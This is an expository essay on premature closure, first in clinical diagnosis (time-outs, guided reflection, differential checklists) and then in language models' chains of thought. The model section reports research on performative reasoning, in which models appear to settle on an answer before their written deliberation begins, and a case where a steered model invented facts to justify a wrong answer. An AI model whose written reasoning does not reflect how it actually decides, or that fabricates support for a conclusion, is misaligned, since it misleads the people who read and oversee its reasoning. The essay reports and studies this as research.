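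The pauses themselves seem to have done little. They lasted 80 seconds on average and increased the number of diagnoses under consideration from 4.3 to 6.5. But the list led a physician to replace a wrong diagnosis with the right one in only one of 53 patients, whose swollen legs were due to medication, not kidney failure. That one correction cannot account for a gap of more than six percentage points. The rest may be chance, or physicians may have thought harder from the start because they knew the list was coming.

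To examine whether time-outs are practical, Huang, Kriegel and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting*, sent alerts to primary care clinicians in Boston when they saw an urgent care patient who had already been to urgent care within the past two weeks. A return visit is a sensible trigger because it may mean that the first diagnosis was wrong, and it does not depend on the clinician feeling unsure. The clinicians responded to 82 of 135 alerts (61%) and reported that 13% of the alerts led them to do something new. Six months later, the diagnosis had changed in 13% of cases. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the pauses prevented any errors.

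In *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication* (Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues, 2025), nurses on a 48-bed children's unit could call the time-out. This could help when the doctor sees no reason to doubt the diagnosis. Nurses called 13 time-outs in six months. Nearly half led to further investigation, and two led the team to step up the child's care. This study also had no comparison group.

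Doctors often revise an uncertain diagnosis without any time-out, because new results arrive. In *Diagnostic Reboot*, Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021) asked residents to re-examine patients who still had no certain diagnosis after 24 hours in hospital. Doctors ruled out the leading diagnosis in three of the seven patients re-examined this way, but also in 13 of the 25 patients from a period without the intervention. The samples are tiny, but they illustrate why a count of changed diagnoses after a time-out means little without a comparison group.

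Garber, Lam and colleagues ran a much larger study, *An EHR integrated intervention to prevent diagnostic errors in acute care*, at a Boston hospital. They combined a five-step time-out with a patient questionnaire and an algorithm that estimated each patient's risk of misdiagnosis. They estimated that the error rate fell from 20.9% before the programme (339 cases) to 16.5% afterwards (336 cases), but the difference was not statistically significant. A later analysis suggested fewer harmful errors among high-risk patients, but the team had not planned that comparison in advance.

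Even a significant fall would have been hard to attribute to the time-out, which was only one of the programme's three components. The COVID-19 pandemic changed both the patients and the hospital between the two periods, and the clinicians who judged whether each case contained an error had taken part in the programme themselves.

None of these studies tested whether patients recover better or live longer when doctors take time-outs. Garber and colleagues came closest by counting harmful errors. *iDISCERN, a DIGITAL DIAGNOSTIC TIME-OUT APPLICATION* measured residents' reactions to uncertainty and their views on the tool's usability, which are further from patient outcomes.

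### Weighing findings for and against each diagnosis

Guided reflection has produced better results. The clinician writes down a first diagnosis and the plausible alternatives. For each one, they list the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and any expected findings that are absent. They then rank the diagnoses and choose again.

For the lawyer with abdominal pain, a student would list the earlier prostate cancer and the irregular liver as support for recurrent cancer. The spider naevi would not fit that diagnosis, but they and the heavy drinking would fit cirrhosis. A student who merely paused might go over the cancer history again and become more confident that the cancer had recurred. Writing out the comparison makes it harder to ignore a finding that does not fit.

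Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, reviewed 44 studies of cognitive interventions involving 4,380 medical professionals. For guided reflection, they calculated a moderate pooled effect of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If this effect is in standard deviations, as is usual, a typical clinician who reflected would score higher than about 65% of those who did not, compared with 50% if reflection made no difference. Problems with the other studies prevented the reviewers from pooling results for bias workshops, checklists or any other intervention, so the review does not show how reflection compares with them.

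*Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (2013), by Bass, Geddes and colleagues, appears to show a much larger effect. Nine kidney specialists with more than ten years' experience and six residents in the same specialty each diagnosed ten cases. They first gave a diagnosis from a short summary with little more than the main complaint, the patient's age and sex, and the setting, and then received the rest of the case. They were told to list findings for and against each diagnosis in half the cases, and in the other half to draw a diagram of the possible causes and use it to interpret the new information.

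The specialists' accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6%, and the residents' from 40.0% to 70.0%. The participants changed 35% of their diagnoses, and 96% of those changes corrected a wrong answer. Experienced doctors who had committed to a diagnosis on very little evidence were evidently willing to change it.

But the doctors received new information between the two diagnoses, and that alone would have improved their accuracy. Bass and colleagues had no group that saw the rest of the case without instructions, so they could not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the information. The specialists' behaviour suggests that the information mattered a great deal. They failed to draw the diagram in 70% of the cases that called for one, yet their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets of instructions.

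A fair test of reflection keeps the information the same and compares reflection with an ordinary second look. In one such experiment, 167 physicians reconsidered initial diagnoses for difficult cases. Some had instructions to look for supporting evidence, some for contradictory evidence and some for both, while the rest had no instructions.

| Instruction for the second look | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Gain |
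|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Look for supporting evidence | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Look for contradictory evidence | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Look for both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The instructed groups gained more, as expected if the structure helps. But the four groups' final scores did not differ significantly, so the advantage over a plain second look remains unproven. Searching for contradictory evidence did not produce the largest gain, although it should be the best protection against premature closure.

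Pausing without reviewing the case probably helps even less than a second look. In *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, researchers interrupted residents halfway through written cases, with word puzzles in one experiment and medically relevant tasks in another. The interruptions had no measurable effect on accuracy. They were meant to disturb the residents' reasoning, not improve it, but they did take the residents away from their first impressions for a while.

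Reflection can also fail when the clinician has too few alternatives to compare. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* reports a trial of a short and a long version of the exercise. The long version required six alternative diagnoses, but students supplied only three on average. The cases may have been too difficult, and students doing the long version may have rushed because they had no more time than those doing the short one.

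## The Berlin checklist experiment and the pooled evidence on checklists

A differential checklist lists alternative diagnoses that doctors may not think of themselves. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested whether such a list improves diagnosis and whether telling people to name alternatives works just as well.

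### Six patients with breathlessness

Ninety fourth-year medical students at the Charité in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients on a computer. All six patients had breathlessness, and the same actor played them in short videos, with different make-up and symptoms. Students could then choose from 30 tests, including the patient's history, heart sounds, an ECG and a chest X-ray, and had to interpret the results themselves. They stopped testing when they felt ready, typed a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 10 to 100. Three specialists marked the diagnoses without knowing what help each student had received.

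Thirty students had no aid. Another 31 received a prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank these before choosing one, much as researchers now ask language models to list rival hypotheses. The remaining 29 received the same prompt and an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses. Kämmer and colleagues used two versions of the list, each containing the right diagnosis for three of the six patients, so that each patient's diagnosis was present for some students and missing for others. They also warned the students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

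| Condition | Final accuracy | Time per case | Tests ordered (of 30) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.49 | 2 min 59 s | 24 | 59 |
| Prompt only | 0.53 | 3 min 28 s | 22 | 65 |
| Prompt and list with the right diagnosis | 0.75 | 3 min 52 s | 23 | 73 |
| Prompt and list without the right diagnosis | 0.43 | 4 min 20 s | 23 | 68 |

Only the list with the right diagnosis made a significant difference to accuracy. The prompt alone raised accuracy by four percentage points, but after adjustment for case difficulty, the true effect could be between a loss of five points and a gain of 14. The prompted students had also scored higher on a knowledge test beforehand (61% against 57% for the other groups), which could account for some of their lead. The team chose the sample size to detect large effects, so a modest benefit from the prompt remains possible.

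The two list conditions differed only in whether the list included the right diagnosis. The same students followed the same instructions with lists of the same length. Their accuracy was 0.75 when the list included the right diagnosis and 0.43 when it did not. If consulting a list and thinking again had helped by itself, students should have improved in both conditions. Extra time cannot explain the benefit either, because students spent longest on the cases where the list lacked the right diagnosis and got those wrong most often.

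The printed list changed which diagnoses students considered but did not lead them to consider more. They wrote down an average of 3.7 diagnoses with the prompt alone, 3.4 with a list that included the right answer and 3.9 with one that did not. None of the aids significantly affected how many tests students ordered or how relevant the tests were. Students in every condition ordered about three-quarters of the available tests, so a lack of information probably caused few of their errors. However, tests cost nothing in the simulation, so the experiment does not show whether a list would lead to needless tests on a hospital ward.

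### Thinking of the diagnosis and choosing it

A student who uses a checklist has to write the right diagnosis on their own list and then choose it over the others. Kämmer and colleagues reported how often students listed the right diagnosis, but not how often they chose it once listed. Dividing final accuracy by the listing rate gives a rough estimate of the second rate.

| Condition | Right diagnosis on the student's own list | Final accuracy | Estimated chance of choosing it once listed |
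|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 69% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Prompt and list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Prompt and list without the right diagnosis | 66% | 0.43 | 0.65 |

The calculation assumes that no student gave the right final diagnosis without first writing it on their list. If some did, the true chances of choosing it after listing it are lower than the table shows. The figure of 0.84 may be especially inflated, because a student who could see the diagnosis on the printed sheet might not have copied it out.

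The helpful list improved accuracy mostly by getting more students to think of the correct diagnosis. If students with the list had chosen no better than those with only the prompt, the increase in students listing the correct diagnosis, from 69% to 89%, would have raised accuracy from 53% to about 68%. That is 15 of the 22 percentage points between the two conditions. The remaining seven points came from better choices, or from students who chose the right diagnosis without writing it down.

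The printed list seems to have reminded students of diseases they had learned about but failed to recall. It presumably added the right diagnosis in cases where they would not have thought of it. Students might be expected to know less about those diseases, so it is surprising that their choices did not get worse. If they had known nothing about the diseases, they would have had little reason to choose them. In 11% of cases, however, the right answer was on the sheet and students still did not write it down.

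When the printed list lacked the right diagnosis, students thought of it almost as often as with the prompt alone (66% against 69%), but then chose it less often (0.65 against 0.77). The estimate of 0.65 rests on fewer than 60 cases in which a student had listed the right diagnosis, so the difference in how often they chose it could easily be due to chance. If it is real, perhaps students trusted the list and doubted a diagnosis that was not on it, or perhaps the list supplied more attractive wrong answers.

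### The risk of an incomplete list

Kämmer and colleagues question the overall value of these checklists, because no list can include every disease and an incomplete one might do harm. Their results suggest that even a quite incomplete list can help on average. If the list contains the right diagnosis for a fraction *p* of patients, the expected accuracy is 0.75*p* + 0.43(1 − *p*). This exceeds the 0.49 of unaided students when *p* is above about 0.19, and the 0.53 of prompted students when *p* is above about 0.31. A sensible list of the common causes of breathlessness would easily pass both thresholds.

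An average can hide harm to particular patients, however. Lists tend to leave out rare diseases, which doctors are already likely to miss. If a list makes doctors less willing to choose a disease that is not on it, patients with rare diseases will be harmed.

The effect on confidence is also worrying. After adjustment for case difficulty and whether the answer was right, students were about ten points more confident with either list than with no aid, even though the incomplete list had not improved their accuracy. A doctor who has worked through 17 possibilities may feel that the search was thorough and be less willing to reopen it, so a checklist meant to prevent premature closure could encourage it. The experiment did not test this, because students moved on to the next patient after each diagnosis. It also found no significant difference between conditions in how well students' confidence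 distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but six cases per student are too few to measure this well.

### What the reviews found

The gain in the Berlin experiment from a checklist that included the correct diagnosis was unusually large. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) pooled 29 controlled experiments, with 2,732 participants, on tools meant to improve clinical reasoning at work, a broader category than checklists. The results varied considerably, and chance could not explain about 70% of the variation between studies. Excluding three studies that had trained participants with the tool before testing them lowered that figure to 38%.

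The remaining 26 studies showed a small benefit of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). A typical person using a tool would score higher than about 58% of people without one. The effect is about half the 0.38 an earlier review calculated for guided reflection. Staal and colleagues consider the benefit of the tools clinically important, and even a small improvement would matter if an inexpensive tool produced it across millions of diagnoses.

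They found no significant differences between subgroups and could not identify any feature that made a tool work better. The tools may still differ in how well they work, because with only 26 studies, a comparison between subgroups can easily miss a real difference. An average of 0.20 could also come from a mixture of tools that help a lot and tools that do nothing. In the Berlin experiment, even the same checklist helped with some patients and not with others.

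Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues reviewed checklists specifically in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*. Of the 14 studies that measured an effect on diagnosis, seven found an improvement, six found none and one had mixed results. The review's summary describes these as 14 checklists, but several of the studies tested the same one.

The more rigorous studies were less favourable to checklists. Four of the five studies that compared diagnoses before and after using a checklist reported an improvement, but only two of the six randomised trials did. In a before-and-after study, participants return to a case they have already seen, and some would correct their mistakes without a checklist. Many of the reported gains were also modest. For example, a checklist for examining the heart raised accuracy from 46% to 51%. On X-rays with several abnormalities, clinicians found 50% of them with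 a checklist and 42% without one.

Al-Khafaji and colleagues conclude that task checklists, such as the steps for reading an ECG, look more promising than cognitive checklists, which are aimed at thinking. Five of seven studies of task checklists found fewer errors, compared with four of ten studies of cognitive checklists. But three of those five studies tested the same ECG checklist. The cognitive category also combines lists of possible diagnoses with questions about bias, so the comparison cannot show which of these works better.

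### Knowledge checklists and bias checklists

Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, compared the two approaches directly. They recruited 40 first-year residents and 21 senior cardiology trainees in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands, and randomly assigned them to three groups. For each of 20 ECGs, participants wrote an interpretation, then checked it on a new screen and revised it if necessary.

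The control group was told only to check carefully. The bias group's checklist had five questions, including whether they had been comprehensive, whether a cognitive bias had affected their judgement and what the worst case would be. The knowledge group's checklist had six features of the ECG: rate, rhythm, axis (the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity), hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) and intervals. Both checklist groups were taught to use their checklists, and all three groups practised on six ECGs.

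Half of the 20 test ECGs were designed to provoke a bias. Five had more than one important diagnosis, to tempt participants to stop after finding the first. Another five came with a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as a nurse's concern about atrial fibrillation in a patient who did not have it. The researchers counted both missed diagnoses and wrong additions as errors, so participants could not improve their score just by listing more diagnoses.

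| Errors per ECG | Control | Bias checklist | Knowledge checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents: ordinary ECGs | 1.13 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| First-year residents: wrong suggestion | 1.84 | 1.75 | 1.34 |
| First-year residents: several diagnoses | 2.60 | 2.25 | 2.36 |
| Senior trainees: ordinary ECGs | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Senior trainees: wrong suggestion | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Senior trainees: several diagnoses | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.29 |

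Neither checklist significantly reduced errors. The bias checklist did not help even on the ECGs designed to provoke the biases it named. Over all 20 ECGs, first-year residents averaged about 1.4 errors per ECG with either checklist, compared with 1.7 in the control group. If this improvement is real, the knowledge checklist worked no better than the bias checklist. Senior trainees made slightly more errors with either checklist than without one.

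Participants revised only 97 of their 1,220 interpretations, and the revised versions contained about as many errors as the originals (1.86 per ECG versus 1.87). A checklist that people use after reaching a conclusion can help only if they are willing to reconsider. In Berlin, by contrast, students had the checklist from the start.

"Knowledge" also refers to different things in the two experiments. The Berlin checklist named diseases, so a student could find the answer on it, while the ECG checklist mostly named features to inspect, which any resident should already know about. The ECG checklist can remind someone to look at the intervals, but it doesn't explain what an abnormal interval means. Its null result is therefore evidence against reminding people what to inspect, but not against giving them possible diagnoses.

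Another direct comparison gives some support to lists of diagnoses. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes an experiment in which Shimizu and colleagues gave medical students written cases with either a list of possible diagnoses or a general checklist that included a diagnostic time-out. The list of diagnoses improved accuracy on difficult cases, but the general checklist did not. On easy cases, using a checklist lowered accuracy. Sibbald and colleagues point out that the differences were very small and did not appear consistently in the same type of case.

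Other tests of bias checklists have mostly found no overall benefit. O'Sullivan and Schofield found none with the SLOW tool. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017), in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, tested the four-question checklist that doctors in Malaysia later discussed. They taught it to 48 final-year students and compared them with 40 who had not learned it. The students received new findings about a patient and judged how these changed the value of a proposed action, such as ordering an ECG. The median score was 18.65 out of 30 for students taught the checklist and 18.15 for the others, and the difference was not significant.

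The trained students did score higher in the first half of the test (9.15 against 8.18 out of 15), but not in the second half (9.58 against 9.81). Some said they had spent too long on the first few cases and had to rush the rest, so Chew and colleagues suggest that the checklist helps when there is time to use it. This is plausible, but they seem to have split the test in half only after finding no difference overall. An earlier five-case study of the same checklist found a clear improvement.

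### How much of the benefit comes from content

The same ECG checklist that failed in 2019 had worked in a smaller experiment. Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, asked 16 cardiology residents to interpret 12 difficult ECGs and then check their answers. The residents used the six-item checklist for half the ECGs and were only told to check their interpretation for the other half. They initially made about 1.5 errors per ECG. They corrected 0.27 errors per ECG with the checklist, nearly a fifth of the total, and 0.04 with the instruction alone.

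Eye tracking showed that residents spent 32 seconds checking with the checklist, compared with 21 without it, and looked at 65% of the ECG's 12 leads (recordings of the heart from different angles) instead of 55%. They also made more small eye movements within a single lead, which suggests that they were examining details. The checklist may therefore have helped by making them look at the ECG again, but the researchers acknowledge that the extra time alone could explain the benefit.

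In an earlier experiment by the same team, doctors examined a simulated patient's heart and then reviewed their diagnosis with a checklist. The checklist helped only if they could examine the simulator again, not if they went through the items from memory. This fits the idea that a checklist of features works by making people look again.

The 2015 and 2019 results may differ because of how many errors there were to correct and how hard people tried to correct them. The senior trainees in 2019 were at a similar stage of training to the residents in 2015, but made only 0.6 errors per ECG and spent 11 seconds on revision. An eye-tracking experiment may also have encouraged people to check more thoroughly than they would on an online test.

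Most of the benefit in Berlin thus came from the checklist's content. Listing the correct diagnosis raised accuracy far more than telling people to think of alternatives did. The evidence is weaker for checklists that only direct attention to features, and weakest for those that contain questions about bias. People still have to consult a list for it to help, and they may need to return to the evidence, but checking without useful content has achieved little.

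Even a good checklist can only help people who would not have thought of the diagnosis themselves. Among the Berlin students who wrote down their ideas, 98% listed pneumonia when the patient had it, which left almost nothing for a checklist to add. Only 45% listed ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, when that was the cause. Experienced doctors probably overlook fewer possible diagnoses than students do, which may be why the differential checklist corrected so few diagnoses in the Iowa trial with real patients.

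## When a model settles on its answer during a chain of thought

Clinical researchers can only infer when a doctor settled on a diagnosis, using evidence such as reading times or the questions the doctor asked. Language models are easier to study because researchers can stop a model at any point in its chain of thought, make it answer, and let an undisturbed copy carry on. They mostly do this with exam questions and puzzles that contain everything needed to solve them, so the experiments study settling early rather than gathering too little information.

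### The forced-answer probe

A forced-answer probe cuts off a chain of thought partway through and makes the model answer immediately. Researchers first let the model finish and save its reasoning and final answer. They then cut a copy of the reasoning, say after the third paragraph, and add text that ends the reasoning and begins an answer, so that the next token has to be the answer. On a multiple-choice question, they can measure the probability the model gives each option. They repeat this at later cuts and compare each forced answer with the final one.

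Suppose a model receives the invented case of diseases A, B and C with the positive test result, and its final answer is B. Researchers make it answer before it starts reasoning and after each quarter of its reasoning. If the answers are A, B, B, B and B, the model settled on B in the first quarter. If they are A, A, A, A and B, it settled on B in the last quarter.

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token as it processes text. They train a small separate classifier, called an activation probe, to predict the model's final answer from these numbers, whether or not that answer is correct. The probe adds no text and does not interrupt the model.

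The two methods can give different results. A forced answer shows the answer the model would give if stopped, but the interruption is unnatural, and the model may do extra computation while producing the answer. An activation probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the final answer, but the model may not yet be using that information. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports such a test on Gemma-2 9B, a small Google model. A probe could often predict the answer before the chain of thought began, and pushing the activations towards a different answer influenced both the reasoning and the conclusion. When the model was pushed towards a wrong answer, its reasoning sometimes included invented facts that supported that answer.

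### Early answers on easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues used both methods on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (the May 2025 version) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects that mostly test recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Both sets have four options per question.

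Boppana and colleagues added a third method, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning up to each cut and predicted the answer it seemed to be heading toward, or gave no prediction if the text did not yet indicate one. If the forced answer or the activation probe can identify the final answer long before Gemini can, the reasoning model has settled on an answer without stating it in the text. They call such reasoning performative.

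On the easier questions, the forced answers and the activation probe predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses (41%), the activation probe's confidence in one answer was at least 90% from the first step to the last. The same was true of 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 responses (24%). One of these questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in option B did not change.

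On the harder questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Averaged over the whole chain, the activation probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer 88% of the time on MMLU-Redux and 68% on GPQA-Diamond. Some of this gap may exist because the team trained the probe only on the easier questions, but the forced answers, which needed no training, also improved gradually on the harder ones.

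The team quantified the contrast by measuring how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the chain. A large value means the probe could detect something that the reader picked up only later, and a value near zero means the two accuracies rose together.

| Model (March 2026) | Easier questions (MMLU-Redux) | Harder questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
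| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS's score on the harder questions was still about half its score on the easier ones, so it seems to have settled early on some of the harder ones too. The measure also compares only rates of improvement, so it would not detect a probe that stayed ahead of the reader by a constant margin.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. When the team repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the activation probe's average accuracy rose from 55% for the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) to 73% for the largest (32 billion). A large model can probably recall an answer that a small one has to work out.

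### Visible changes of mind

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider", which might be mere habit if the model has already settled on its answer. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark every paragraph in which DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself, questioned an earlier step or had a sudden insight. Such paragraphs made up 4.5% of paragraphs in ordinary responses and 2.0% in responses where the activation probe was confident throughout. The figures for GPT-OSS were 9.6% and 5.3%.

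Visible changes of mind are therefore more common when the answer is still open. According to the paper's abstract, they occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but the halving in the published rates is a weaker result. By a rough calculation from those rates, about one in seven of DeepSeek-R1's apparent changes of mind came in responses where the probe's prediction held steady throughout.

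Some changes of answer were clearly genuine. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, it at first leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the difference between the two versions came up in the chain of thought, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched.

The timing was less consistent. On the easier questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write that it was reconsidering when it was within ten steps of a shift in the probe's output, which suggests that the written doubt followed an internal change. The pattern did not hold for the harder questions, and the results for GPT-OSS were mixed and varied with the number of steps in the window. The word "wait" is weak evidence that the answer is unsettled, but it does not show when the answer changed.

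### How often an early wrong answer survives

Settling early matters most when the answer is wrong. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (October 2026) asked two models each question twice, first for a direct answer without reasoning and then for an answer with full reasoning. They counted how many of the wrong direct answers stayed the same after reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; MuSR, a set of long stories such as murder mysteries; and DetectBench, which requires combining clues in a text. The last column is the product of the two before it.

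| Model and benchmark (October 2026) | Direct answer wrong | Same wrong answer after reasoning | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 52% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, MuSR | 42% | 62% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, DetectBench | 44% | 36% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, MMLU-Pro | 41% | 32% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, MuSR | 38% | 59% | 22% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, DetectBench | 39% | 35% | 14% |

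On two of the three benchmarks, reasoning changed about two-thirds or more of the wrong answers, though not always to the right one. On the MuSR stories, most of the wrong answers did not change. The number of options partly explains the difference. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, but a MuSR murder mystery may have only two suspects, so a model that is wrong both before and after reasoning must name the same suspect each time.

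A repeated error also does not show that the first answer caused the second. If a model lacks a piece of knowledge, or the wording of a story misleads it, it may make the same error each time it starts afresh. Shen and Yao found that when they sampled 20 answers to a question and the majority was wrong, the errors tended to concentrate on one option. Clinical reviewers face the same difficulty when they try to tell premature closure from missing knowledge.

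Another of their tests suggests that models do not simply favour their first idea. They showed Qwen3-8B two of its own answers to a question, one from partway through its reasoning and one from the end, without saying which was which. When the answers differed, it chose the later one 98% of the time on MuSR and 95% on MMLU-Pro. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 0% of the time on MuSR and 7% on MMLU-Pro.

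In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, multiple-choice questions about pictures. For each question it got wrong, they scored every option before the reasoning and after each quarter of it. They counted an error as premature if the wrong option had the highest score at the midpoint and at every later point. On average across five sets of questions, 33.8% of errors were premature.

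When the model ended up choosing a wrong option, the correct option had on average begun slightly ahead, at 0.285 to 0.268. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it kept the lead. The reasoning seems to have moved the model away from the correct option, though these margins are so small that it may be too strong to say the model had "settled" in the first quarter.

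Pan and colleagues measured how much a picture supported each option by replacing the picture with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and recording how far the option's score fell. By the end of the reasoning, the picture still supported the correct option more strongly than the wrong one (0.074 against 0.015), but the written text outweighed that support. When they left the text alone and shifted some of the model's attention back to the relevant parts of the picture, the model corrected 7% to 18% of its wrong answers and changed 1% to 3% of its right answers to wrong ones.

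The 33.8% figure has the same weakness as the 2005 study of 100 diagnostic errors, because it comes only from failures. Pan and colleagues did not report how often the model had settled on the correct option by the midpoint when it answered correctly. If that happened just as often, settling by the midpoint would not distinguish good reasoning from bad.

### The hypothesis lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, proposed in June 2026 a simple theory of why early errors might survive. They call it hypothesis lock-in, and it has three stages:

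1. The model draws a first hypothesis, *h*, at random, with probabilities that depend on the question.
2. It writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on the question, on *h* and on everything written so far.
3. It gives an answer and a confidence level based on the whole text.

Under this theory, the model draws *h* at the start and is then more likely to write text that agrees with *h* than text that contradicts it. As the model writes more, it accumulates support for *h* and becomes more confident, but whether its answer is right still depends only on *h*.

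Suppose a model's first hypothesis is right for 60% of questions. A model that never abandons that hypothesis will be right 60% of the time however long it reasons. If its average confidence rises from 60% to 90% as it writes, it becomes overconfident by 30 percentage points.

The second stage describes how any language model writes, and it does not produce lock-in by itself. A sentence such as "this cannot be right, because the patient has no fever" also becomes part of the text and pushes later tokens away from *h*. Lock-in follows only if the model rarely writes such sentences, or ignores them when it does. Hiremath and Hiremath assume this, but acknowledge that real models can revise a first hypothesis partway through.

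Their experiment does not support the strong version of the theory. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, with instructions to reason not at all, briefly, step by step or exhaustively. Accuracy was 0.461 with no reasoning, 0.732 with brief reasoning, 0.653 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.739 with exhaustive reasoning. Under strict lock-in, accuracy should not have risen and overconfidence should have grown. But the gap between average confidence and accuracy fell from 0.49 with no reasoning to 0.245 with exhaustive reasoning. The best evidence for lock-in is the drop in accuracy from brief to step-by-step reasoning and a few wrong answers, such as one about a syllogism, that the model repeated with full confidence after brief reasoning.

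The data are also incomplete. Only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence level, and a model may be more likely to give an unusable response when it is unsure. The reported calibration errors, between 0.015 and 0.104, are too small to be right if they come from the same responses as the overconfidence figures. Calibration error averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, so it cannot be smaller than the overall gap.

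### How much failure early commitment explains

Two studies counted the errors in long chains of thought. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested models on grid puzzles. In Bridges, for example, the solver joins numbered islands with the right number of bridges. In Undead, the solver places monsters in a grid of mirrors so that the right number are visible from each edge. GPT-5-mini read 750 of DeepSeek V3.2's attempts and gave each up to three labels from a list of errors. The label "premature commitment" meant that DeepSeek adopted a provably wrong arrangement and kept it for at least three steps.

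Of the 455 failed attempts, 32% were labelled as premature commitment and 33% as repeated reasoning, and in 76% the model eventually gave up. On hard Bridges puzzles, 14% of all attempts had the premature commitment label, and 60% of attempts failed in the benchmark's main test. Even if every labelled attempt would otherwise have succeeded, premature commitment would explain less than a quarter of those failures. On hard Pattern puzzles, in which the solver shades squares to match clues, 66% of attempts had the label, so premature commitment could explain most of the failures.

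*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter method on 11,718 chains of thought from Qwen3-8B. A language model translated each step into a standard form, and an ordinary program checked whether the step followed from what Qwen3-8B had already established. The tasks were logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

One error type is premature finalisation, which means committing to an answer that the task or the model's own results contradict. For example, a player who must make 24 using all of the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6 makes this error by answering 4 × 6, which leaves out the 2 and the 3. A correct answer is 4 × 6 × (3 − 2). Premature finalisation occurred in 7% of chains, while steps that did not follow from earlier results occurred in 74%.

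Premature finalisation often resulted from an earlier mistake. On the 24 Game, 66% of the 915 cases rested on a step that did not follow, and in 67% the model had checked the faulty result and accepted it. The main problem in these cases was that the model could not recognise a bad step, rather than that it stopped looking. Chains with premature finalisation had ten times the odds of ending wrong, but this is largely true by definition, because a wrong final answer counts as premature finalisation. When Li and colleagues included only commitments that the model later revised, the tenfold difference in odds fell to about twofold.

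Neither *ARBOR* nor *TopoBench* measured early commitment the way a forced-answer probe does. *ARBOR* counts a finalisation as premature when the evidence does not support it, and 70% of these came in the last third of the chain. The *TopoBench* label covers only wrong arrangements and can apply at any point.

In 47% of chains, Qwen3-8B made the opposite error and abandoned a hypothesis that could still have led to a solution. Depending on the task, between a sixth and a third of its failed chains contained a complete correct solution that the model then abandoned.

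### Whether models recover from a planted error

Counting errors cannot show what caused a failure, because a model that is already failing may also keep a wrong arrangement. Maniparambil and colleagues therefore inserted the error themselves. They gave DeepSeek V3.2 about 300 puzzles of each type with roughly the first 15% of the solution filled in, and asked it to continue. In one condition, they replaced this correct start with a wrong one that differed from the solution from the first move but did not yet break any obvious rule.

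| Puzzles solved by DeepSeek V3.2 (2026) | Correct start | Wrong start |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges, easy | 92% | 94% |
| Bridges, medium | 82% | 43% |
| Bridges, hard | 32% | 8% |
| Bridges, all | 66% | 45% |
| Undead, easy | 81% | 74% |
| Undead, medium | 44% | 26% |
| Undead, hard | 9% | 0% |
| Undead, all | 45% | 33% |

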